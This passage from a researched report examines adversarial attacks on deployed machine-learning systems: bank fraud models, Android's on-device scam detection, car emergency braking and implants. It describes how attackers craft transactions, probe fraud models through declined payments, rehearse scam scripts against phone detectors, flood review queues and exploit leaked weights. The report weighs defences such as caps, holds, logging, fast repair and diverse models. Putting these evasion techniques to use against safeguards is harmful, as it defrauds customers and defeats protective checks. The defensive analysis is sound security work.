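The 50 ms figure comes from Mastercard (2024). In a sales sheet, Mastercard promises card issuers decisions in under 125 ms. The network scores 143 billion transactions a year, or about 4,500 a second. Spending one minute on each would take about 1.4 million full-time human reviewers.

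The last step in the table is a useful default because it returns the customer's money when the confirmation does not arrive. Someone who disrupts the connection between two banks can therefore make honest transfers fail, but cannot use the disruption to make a fraudulent one succeed.

The same regulation also moves the slow sanctions check out of the ten-second window. Banks must now check their customers against asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and they no longer screen individual instant transfers against those lists. Fraud checks are harder to move out of the window because much of the evidence is in the transfer itself.

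The scoring runs on servers, so a fraudster cannot extract the model by buying a phone. They can still learn about it from leaked files, from parts of the checks that a bank ships in its app, such as face recognition, or by submitting payments and noting the results. Submitting payments is slow and expensive because the fraudster can lose a stolen card with each attempt.

### Models that run on the customer's phone

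Android's scam-call detection runs on the phone. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the Pixel 9 and later models use Gemini Nano, a small language model, while earlier phones use other on-device models. The model analyses the conversation for patterns typical of fraud, such as a caller asking for payment in gift cards. When it finds one, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. The phone does not end the call or stop a payment.

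A false warning therefore does little harm, and a missed scam leaves the customer no worse off than without the feature, unless they take the silence as a sign that the caller is honest. Detection is off by default, and Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* says that it never runs on calls with the user's contacts. The article also describes an IT professional who believed a caller posing as his bank until the warning appeared. Google chose the story, so it is weak evidence of how often the warnings work, but it illustrates why a warning can help even someone who knows about these scams.

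A scammer can buy one of these phones and rehearse a script on it until no warning appears, without extracting the model's weights or risking a stolen card. This makes the model on the phone easier to practise against than one on a bank's server. An attacker has less to gain from forcing a false warning, since they would have to influence what an honest caller says.

When Android does more than warn, it mostly follows fixed rules:

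- If a customer opens a participating bank's app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number, the phone shows a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*.
- If a caller appears to be from a participating bank but the bank's app cannot confirm the call, the phone hangs up. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes this as a defence against faked caller numbers.
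- During a call with an unknown contact, the phone refuses to turn on developer options, which scammers can use to weaken its security, as Sharma (2026), in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, reports.

These rules do not depend on what the caller says, so a scammer cannot get past them just by changing the wording. A scammer can still avoid some of them, for instance by persuading the victim to save the number as a contact before opening the bank's app. Mistakes are also easy to correct. If the phone hangs up on a real bank employee because the bank's app is faulty, the customer can ring the bank.

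Text messages leave more time to consult a larger model. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an optional mode that sends conversations with unknown senders to larger models in the cloud, while the phone's own model checks unfamiliar links before the user opens them.

### What each action costs if the model is wrong

A bank has more choices than a car's emergency brake, and its mistakes differ greatly in how long they last.

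| Action | Harm if the model is wrong | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a card payment | A fraudster gets goods or services | The customer disputes the charge, and the bank or shop bears the loss |
| Approve an instant transfer | A fraudster gets money and can move it at once | The recipient's bank returns whatever is left |
| Decline | An honest customer cannot pay | The customer tries again or pays another way |
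| Ask for further authentication | A short delay, and some customers give up | The customer completes the check |
| Hold | The payment arrives hours or days late | The bank releases or returns the money |
| Freeze the account | The customer loses access to all the money in it | The bank lifts the freeze after a review |

Asking for a code or a fingerprint is often the least disruptive response to a doubtful card payment. It stops a thief who has only the card number, but not a scammer who has persuaded the real customer to pay, because the customer will pass the check. Scammers also try to intercept codes by having the victim's calls forwarded. Pogorelec reports that Android will stop apps from turning on call forwarding in the background and will warn users who type in a forwarding code.

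A card payment leaves time to correct a mistake after approval. The shop normally receives the money a day or more later, and the customer usually has months to dispute the charge. The customer can get the money back even if the goods are gone.

Money sent by instant transfer is available to the recipient within ten seconds, and the recipient can send it to another account just as quickly. If the victim notices after 20 minutes, the money could in principle have passed through 120 accounts. Each bank involved has to find what remains and establish that it is allowed to take the money back, and cash withdrawals or cryptocurrency purchases can end the trail.

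Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The rule protects customers and gives both banks a reason to stop fraud, but the fraudster still keeps whatever the banks fail to recover.

### How a hold makes time for a person

Holding a payment makes it possible to escalate the case to a person. The model still has to decide within milliseconds, but only whether someone should review the payment. A reviewer can then call the customer, ask who the recipient is and contact the other bank.

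Since 30 October 2024, a bank in the United Kingdom has been able to delay a transfer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. Banks generally have to deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day, but in these cases they can take until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. A transfer ordered on Monday could wait until Friday. The bank must establish its grounds by the end of the next business day, tell the customer about the delay unless the law forbids it, and cover any interest or charges that the delay causes.

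In Brazil, the receiving bank can hold the money. Since November 2021, banks have been able to block a suspicious payment made through Pix, the country's instant payment system, for up to 72 hours in a personal account while they investigate. Pix stays fast for the sender, and the suspected fraudster cannot spend the money during the block. But the block works only if the first receiving bank becomes suspicious immediately. Fraudsters often emptied that account before the victim complained, and in 2025 Brazil's central bank extended its refund procedure to cover money moved on to other accounts.

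The European regulation allows no comparable pause in an instant transfer. Once the ten seconds begin, a bank that suspects fraud has little choice but to refuse the transfer, even if a phone call would have shown that it was legitimate.

Holding a payment is often the conservative action, because the worst consequence is usually a delay. But a late deposit can make someone lose a house, and a shopper at a till won't wait days for a payment to go through. A bank might reasonably hold a first transfer of €8,000 to a new recipient and ask for a fingerprint before an €80 card payment.

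Fraudsters can also attack holds by flooding the review queue. Suppose a bank flags 1,000 transfers a day and each review takes ten minutes. That is about 167 hours of work a day, enough for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If a fraudster makes the model flag another 2,000 transfers a day, the backlog grows by two days' work every day. The bank must then release transfers unchecked or refuse legitimate ones. Such an attack would be difficult, because the fraudster needs many accounts and exposes them to scrutiny. The bank can also review the largest transfers first.

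### Crafted transactions

A fraudster controls only some of the facts that a payment model uses, whereas a person crafting an image can change any pixel. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) assumes that attackers can often manipulate transaction frequency, merchant category, device details and reported income, but treats date of birth and account age as fixed. Experiments that ignore this distinction can make an attack look much easier than it is.

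In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony (2021) tested attacks on a model using 1,000 German loan applications, treating the risky ones as fraud. The attacks could not change 4 of the 20 fields, including age and credit history. Standard attack software failed every time at first because it was set for a model that rejected applications scoring above 0.5, when the actual threshold was 0.192. Once the team gave the software the correct threshold, it succeeded every time, so a fraudster benefits from knowing the threshold as well as the weights.

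In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127. The team treated that field as one the applicant could change, though a real bank might check it.

Cartella and colleagues then tried the method on a different, confidential system that was already in use. They crafted 44 fraudulent transactions using a substitute model and submitted them to the system. It gave 35 of them lower scores than the originals and accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%) without human review. That is far below the 100% in the laboratory, though the two tests used different data and models. The team had also assumed that the attacker had the training data, which few fraudsters would have.

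Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, attacked a simple model trained on 284,807 real card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The attack cut the share of fraud the model caught from 92% to 56%. In the team's example, it changed every input by about 2.2, which lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and moved the time by 2.2 seconds. But 28 of the 30 inputs were abstract combinations of the original details, which the data's publisher had created to protect customers' privacy, and nobody can set those directly when buying something. The result shows that the model is sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't show that a fraudster could make them.

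In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such restrictions matter. They gave the attacker a neural network's weights and counted the altered records that changed the model's decision and were still valid. In a valid loan record, for instance, the instalment must match the amount, interest rate and term. The counts are averages over three runs, on test sets of about 11,800 card records and 26,800 loan records.

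| How the attack searched | Online card payments | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Change anything, then discard invalid records | 0 | 3.7 |
| Keep records valid during the search | 93.7 | 2,071 |
| Also change only fields an attacker controls | 4.3 | 2,832.3 |

Locking fields nearly eliminated the attack on card payments, because the model relied mainly on information that a fraudster cannot change. On the loan data, locking fields made the attack more successful. The likely reason is that the attack changed about 2,830 decisions whether it could alter every field or only those that borrowers control, but altering every field produced invalid records in around a quarter of those cases.

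So even a stolen copy of the weights is of limited use if the model depends on facts the fraudster cannot set. A bank can, for example, rely more on an account's history than on what the customer types. Zeng and colleagues also found that training on crafted records helped on three of their four datasets, while cutting off extreme values did not reliably help.

### Learning from declined payments

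Fraudsters who don't have the model's weights can experiment on the real system. But *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that card fraudsters have no separate practice stage, because each attempt is a real payment and the bank may block the card if it fails. The paper presents a program that learns from the system's responses which amounts and other payment details are most likely to get through.

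In one test on synthetic data, the program could not read or change the spending history of the card or the payment terminal. It attacked a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The two models were almost equally good at catching ordinary fraud.

| Model | Ordinary fraud it missed | Program's success over the first 300 attempts | Over the first 4,000 |
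|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 18% | 24% | 28% |
| Neural network | 19% | 80% | 97% |

The usual accuracy figures would not have shown this difference. If the bank blocked a card after each failure, the program would lose about 2,900 cards in 4,000 attempts against the random forest, but only about 120 against the neural network. The random forest was less robust on real card data, where the program's success rate stayed above 60% even when it controlled only a quarter of the inputs. The team had to choose those inputs at random because the data were anonymised, so they may not be the ones a real fraudster controls.

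People already do something similar by hand. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), which describes a model trained on payment histories, gives the example of someone who switched cards after a rejection but kept the same device and internet address. After a second rejection, they changed both the card and the device, and the third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first. In a group of histories dominated by such evasion, 95.6% of the adjustments after a rejection were at the same merchant, with a median gap of 4.8 minutes. Outside that group, the figures were 70.7% and 22.8 hours.

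A bank or payment company can slow this learning by limiting attempts per merchant, device and internet address, as well as per card. In that example, the address stayed the same. These limits will also catch some honest customers, since people whose card fails at a till often try another straight away.

### Getting an innocent customer blocked

The attacks by Cartella, Fok and Lunghi all try to get fraud approved. Getting an innocent customer blocked is usually easier, because looking suspicious takes less skill than looking normal. Anyone with a victim's card number can attempt strange purchases until the bank blocks the card. An attacker could use a copy of the model to find which purchases raise the fraud score fastest, but hardly needs one.

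Paying money into an account can also taint it. In India, banks froze the accounts of people who had received small sums that police linked to fraud, though some of them knew nothing about it. In 2023 the Kerala High Court ruled on a group of these complaints and told banks to freeze only the amount the police had specified. With this action limit on blocking, someone who sends a shop €20 of stolen money can tie up €20, but not the money the shop needs for wages and rent.

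Even without an attack, fraud models block many honest payments. Before Fok and colleagues attacked their model, only 17% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. On a test set of that size, it would have caught about 90 of 98 frauds and blocked about 0.8% of honest payments, or roughly 440. At that rate, a customer who pays by card 400 times a year would have about three honest payments declined each year. Cartella's loan model, with its low threshold, rejected more than half of the sound applicants and still let the crafted applications through.

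Commercial systems probably do better than these research models, but they also decline many legitimate payments. Javelin Strategy & Research, a consultancy, estimated in 2015 that 15% of American cardholders had had a legitimate payment declined in the previous year. In 2018, Roy Wedge and colleagues tested a new model on 1.85 million transactions from a large bank and reduced false alarms by 54% compared with the bank's existing system. Better detection can spare many honest customers without letting more fraud through, though the test did not include crafted transactions.

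Freezing an account does far more harm than declining a payment, because the customer may be unable to buy food or pay rent. In December 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts over several years because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks. According to the bureau, Wells Fargo could have taken other steps that would not have harmed them. Holding only the suspect deposit would have left customers with access to the rest of their money.

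### A spending cap when the model always fails

Suppose a fraudster has the login details for 200 accounts and can make the bank's model approve every transfer. Each account holds €20,000, and its owner notices the theft within three days. Without a cap, the fraudster can take all €4 million.

If each customer has a limit of €1,000 in any 24 hours, the most the fraudster can take is

200 accounts × €1,000 a day × 3 days = €600,000

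Knowing the model does not help a fraudster raise this total. If the allowance resets at midnight, however, the maximum rises to €800,000, because three full days can span four dates. The fraudster could also take €2,000 from each account within a few minutes by starting just before midnight.

A limit of €1,000 per transfer, with no daily total, gives almost no protection. The fraudster could empty each account with 20 transfers, which would take just over three minutes even at ten seconds apiece. The European regulation lets customers choose either a daily limit or a limit per transfer, and only the daily limit caps the loss in this example.

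The cap also works only if a fraudster can't raise it. Under the regulation, customers should be able to change their limits at any time, with immediate effect. That is convenient for someone buying a car, but a thief with the customer's login can also raise the limit, and a scammer can talk the customer into raising it. A bank can require a separate device to confirm an increase, which would stop many thieves, but a persuasive scammer could still get the customer to confirm it.

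Singapore's three largest banks began offering a stricter version in November 2023. Customers can lock part of their savings against online transfers and have to unlock it in person, for example at a branch. A scammer would have to keep the victim convinced all the way there, but the customer gives up instant access to that money in an emergency.

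## Limiting how long and how widely one crafted input works

An input that fools one unit of a product may fool a million others with the same weights, and it keeps working until someone changes the model. A cap on braking force or daily transfers limits the harm to each car or customer, but not how many an attacker can reach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, point out that many defences fail in this situation, because an attacker who has opened one device also knows the defences on all the others.

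### Adding up the harm

A manufacturer can estimate the total harm from one crafted input by extending the earlier bound on forced actions to include repair time:

exposure = harm per action × actions per device per day × devices reached × days until repair

Suppose a pattern on the backs of lorries makes one model of car brake needlessly. Each stop does 1 unit of harm on average. The pattern reaches 10,000 cars and stops each one twice a day, and the manufacturer takes 30 days to repair them. The exposure is 1 × 2 × 10,000 × 30, or 600,000 units.

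| Remedy | Factor it reduces | Example | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 600,000 |
| Cap on braking force | Harm per action | 1 → 0.5 | 300,000 |
| Limit on repeated stops | Actions per device per day | 2 → 1 | 300,000 |
| Different models in different cars | Devices reached | 10,000 → 4,000 | 240,000 |
| Faster detection and repair | Days until repair | 30 → 3 | 60,000 |

Together, the four remedies would reduce the exposure to 6,000 units. Repair time can often be cut the most, but a fast repair does not help if the attacker strikes everywhere at once, for example by showing an image on thousands of digital billboards in the same minute. Only measures already in place, such as caps and different models, limit the harm from such an attack.

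The formula also works for missed actions, although caps do not reduce them. The number of missed actions per day depends on how often cars meet a real hazard that the attacker has hidden.

The days until repair include the time to notice the problem, find its cause, test a fix and install it. If cars install the fix at a steady rate over ten days, the average car waits five days for it.

### Noticing an attack

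Ordinary crash recorders may miss a forced stop. American rules require a car's event data recorder to save data when the speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 ms, or when an air bag inflates. Braking at 0.7 g changes the speed by only 3.7 km/h in that time, so the recorder may save nothing unless the car is in a collision. The rules also do not require it to save camera images.

A manufacturer can have the car save the images, sensor readings, model outputs and software version whenever it brakes by itself. Ten seconds of video at 30 images a second and 200 kilobytes per image takes up 60 megabytes, so 16 gigabytes of memory could hold more than 250 events. The car can record them without a connection, then upload them later or keep them for a garage to read. If the car braked when it shouldn't have, engineers could run the recorded images through the model again, even if a dealer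 could not reproduce the problem.

A failure to brake is harder to log, because the model's output looks normal. The car could save a recording when the driver brakes hard for something the model did not detect. Otherwise, the first sign of the failure may be a collision. ICDs already store the heart's signal around each treatment, and banks can log every payment decision on their own servers.

Reports from owners can also reveal an attack, but slowly. Suppose the owners of a million cars normally report three false stops a day and an attacker causes two more reports a day. After a week, the manufacturer has about 35 reports instead of 21, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Recording where each stop happened could reveal the attack sooner, since three stops beside the same billboard in one day would look suspicious even if the total were normal. A pattern on a moving lorry would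 be harder to find this way.

### Tesla's recall in October 2021

A manufacturer that knows about false braking can sometimes stop it within hours. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives the dates for a software fault that caused false collision warnings and automatic braking.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 October, late | Tesla released a new software version to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software |
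| 24 October, morning | Owners began to report false warnings and braking |
| 24 October, within hours | Tesla cancelled pending installations, and switched off the warnings and AEB on affected cars or returned them to earlier software |
| 24 October, evening | Engineers had reproduced the fault, found its cause and written a fix |
| 25 October | Tesla began sending out the fix and turned AEB back on in cars that had installed it |
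| 29 October | All but 17 cars had the fix |
| 12 November | Every car had it |

Tesla counted 11,704 cars in its first filing and 11,728 in an amended one that December. It received 39 reports from owners, or about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries. The fault arose when a car woke from a low-power mode and two of its chips failed to communicate properly. The neural networks that processed video then ran less consistently and could wrongly assign other vehicles a negative velocity, which could trigger the brakes.

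A crafted input would be harder to diagnose and fix. Tesla had released the faulty software the night before, so it had an obvious cause to investigate and an earlier version to restore. An attack could begin months after an update, and earlier versions might be just as vulnerable. Tesla's engineers could also reproduce the fault reliably, whereas an attacker might remove the pattern before anyone examined it.

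Switching off AEB stops it from braking falsely, but also from braking for real hazards. Switching it off in a small fleet for a short time would cause few injuries. If AEB prevented the 24,321 injuries a year that NHTSA expects its new standard to prevent, spread evenly over the roughly 280 million cars and light trucks in the US, switching it off on 11,728 cars for a day would cause about 0.003 extra injuries. Switching it off on a million cars for a month would cause about seven. The true numbers would be higher, because NHTSA counted only the improvement over the systems that cars already had. An attacker who wants to suppress braking could try to get AEB switched off by staging enough false stops.

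### How long a repair takes

Cars that are online can receive a fix quickly, and a bank can replace a fraud model on its own servers within minutes once it has tested the new one. Implants take much longer to update. In August 2016, the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters publicised flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought. The FDA approved a firmware update for the pacemakers on 23 August 2017. SC Magazine reported that the update covered 465,000 devices in the United States and that patients had to visit a health care provider to get it.

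Installing the update took about three minutes, according to IBTimes UK, but the FDA advised patients and doctors to discuss its risks and benefits at the next regular visit (CenterWatch, *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*). Patients with a check-up every six months would wait three months on average, even if they all accepted the update. The update for Abbott's defibrillators came later. The FDA approved it for 11 device families on 11 April 2018 (Mulero 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*).

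The FDA was cautious partly because an update can itself impair a pacemaker. It based the following rates on earlier updates, and the numbers show how many cases each rate would mean if all 465,000 patients had the update.

| Problem | Rate | Devices out of 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the device reloads its old firmware | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
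| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

In April 2018, the FDA reported that about 0.62% of the updated pacemakers had an incomplete update, nearly four times the earlier rate. These devices stayed in a backup pacing mode until technical staff intervened and restored all of them.

The pacemaker flaw involved unauthorised radio commands, not a fooled model, and an attacker had to be near the patient. The FDA knew of no one harmed. A slow repair was reasonable because an attacker could reach so few devices. It would be much less reasonable if a crafted input could reach many implants at once.

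### Whether a new model stops the old input

Retraining a model may not remove its mistakes, because the new model learns the same task, usually from the same data. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) crafted images that fooled a leaked model 97.2% of the time. They then trained replacements on the same data plus unrelated images meant to make each version different. The crafted images still fooled a replacement 86.6% of the time.

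Other teams measured much less transfer of attacks between models. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, trained new models with the same design as the old one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, retrained models with different random choices. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, trained 50 versions with different extra images and selected a sequence of eight that resisted attacks crafted against the others in the sequence.

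| Study | Share of crafted images that also fooled another version |
|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | 87% |
| Song and colleagues | 7–17% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 5–27% |
| Ding and colleagues | 2–19% |

Differences in attack strength probably explain part of this range. Song's figures are for the smallest changes that fooled the original model, and the team found that larger changes transferred better. Most images from Shan's standard attack made the leaked model completely confident in the wrong answer. Patterns on a road also usually need large changes, so the low figures may be too optimistic for cars.

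Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify file types and send each file to a suitable malware scanner, and Google had published the network's weights. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. Retraining with a new random seed made the attack transfer less well, but it remained effective. Google then installed a stronger defence, against which a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

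An update can also make a model vulnerable to some crafted inputs that the old version resisted. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that this happened even when the new model was more robust overall. A manufacturer should therefore test each new model on every crafted input it has collected, including those that failed against the old one.

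Shan and colleagues added a filter that uses the leaked model to recognise attacks. A crafted input tends to fit the model it was made for unusually well. The filter calculates the loss for the new model's answer on both models and flags the input if

loss on new model − loss on leaked model ≥ T

where T is a threshold set using ordinary images. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary images, or at least 98.9% while flagging 1%. The team also tested attackers who knew about the filter. One method evaded it 37% of the time when the image fooled the new model, but fewer than 36% of images did so, which gives an overall success rate of at most 13%.

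A car that ignores detections flagged by this filter may ignore a real pedestrian, but if it brakes for them anyway, the filter does not prevent forced stops. At 30 images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag an ordinary image about every three seconds. The filter also has to run every leaked model, so after seven leaks the time to process a large image rose from 13 to 91 ms. A car at 80 km/h travels about 1.7 m in the extra 78 ms.

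Attackers also learn from each leak. In Ding's tests, attackers who combined all seven earlier versions of an object classifier fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding a filter reduced this to 22.5%.

Even a replacement that stops the old input protects devices only temporarily, because the attacker can buy an updated device and search for a new input. Suppose the search takes 20 days after each update and the manufacturer needs 5 days to repair the model once a new attack begins. The attacker then has a working input for 5 days out of every 25, or 20% of the time. If a repair takes 180 days, as it might for implants, the attacker has one 90% of the time.

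### Giving devices different models

A manufacturer can also limit an attack in advance by installing different models in different cars. If it divides the fleet equally among k models, and an input made for one works on a share t of the cars with each of the others, the input works on

1/k + (1 − 1/k) × t

of the fleet. With four models and 20% transfer, that is 40%, as in the earlier example. With 87% transfer it is 90%, so the variation achieves little. Adding more models never reduces the share below t.

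Training a separate model for each car is slow. Zhang, Xu and colleagues needed 3,800 seconds to train each copy of a small image classifier. They also tried adding a different component to each copy, which took 2 kilobytes of storage and 0.4 ms per image. For one attack on traffic signs, 0.5% of the inputs crafted against one copy also fooled another, compared with 7% when the copies were retrained. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 95.8% to 95.3%.

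However, their main tests assumed that attackers could query their own copy but not read its weights. An attacker who had extracted the weights might find the added component, remove it and attack the model that all the copies share. The 2026 study of exposed devices tried to prevent this by changing the weights and the arrangement of the layers. Its method cut the success of attacks carried from one device to another by 49% on average, which would roughly halve the number of devices reached, and by 81% at best.

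Attackers can also compare several copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found in *Adaptive Attractors* that attacks' success rate against the added components rose steadily with the number of copies attackers combined. Their improved version kept the rate to about 15%, even with many copies, but they again assumed that attackers could not read the weights. If a carmaker used only four models, an attacker could buy or rent a car running each one.

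Song and colleagues proposed that each car train its own models while parked. A small onboard computer retrained 20 traffic-sign models in 45 minutes, starting from randomly altered copies of the factory model. With suitable settings, a majority vote of the retrained models was right for about 98% of the signs crafted to fool the factory model. Asking the driver when the models disagreed improved the results, but the car would have asked about one in every 25 ordinary signs, and emergency braking leaves no time to ask. An attacker who knew the method could also train similar models and look for a pattern that fooled most of them.

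Another option is to add randomness to how each device processes images. In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018), small random changes to a model's weights gave less protection as attacks became stronger. Choosing a model at random for each input is not a reliable defence either, since *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) presents an attack designed to defeat it.

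Randomness also does more to prevent forced stops than missed ones if the car waits for ten detections in a row before braking. A pattern with an independent 20% chance of working on each image has almost no chance of forcing a stop, but an 89% chance of breaking any given run of ten pedestrian detections.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The European Union, Japan and others apply both, but the United States does not. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for attacks, respond within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Vehicles must also provide data that investigators can use to analyse attacks.

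Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect updates from tampering, keep track of software versions and check whether an update affects any approved system. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. These rules make Song's proposal hard to use for braking, because a car that retrained its own braking model every night would be running software that no authority had assessed. A manufacturer could more easily get approval for a few fixed variants of the model.

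Neither regulation sets a deadline in days or mentions model weights or crafted inputs. Regulation 155 does list the extraction of proprietary software, which could include weights, as a threat, and it calls for access controls. Those controls no longer help once the weights have leaked, although the manufacturer still has a general duty to respond to new threats.

In the United States, companies that have applied for authorisation of a connected medical device since March 2023 must plan how to find and fix its security flaws. They must provide routine updates on a regular schedule and urgent ones as soon as possible. In its cybersecurity guidance, revised in 2025, the FDA recommends event logs and secure updates. It also asks manufacturers to measure how long they take to develop a fix and how long they take to install it on devices in use. These two times are part of the repair time in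 the exposure formula. Separate guidance from 2016 encourages manufacturers to fix serious flaws within 60 days of learning about them.

The cybersecurity guidance does not specifically address leaked weights. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI lists model theft and crafted inputs among the threats manufacturers should consider, but does not recommend replacing a model after its weights leak. Each manufacturer therefore has to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of updating the model.
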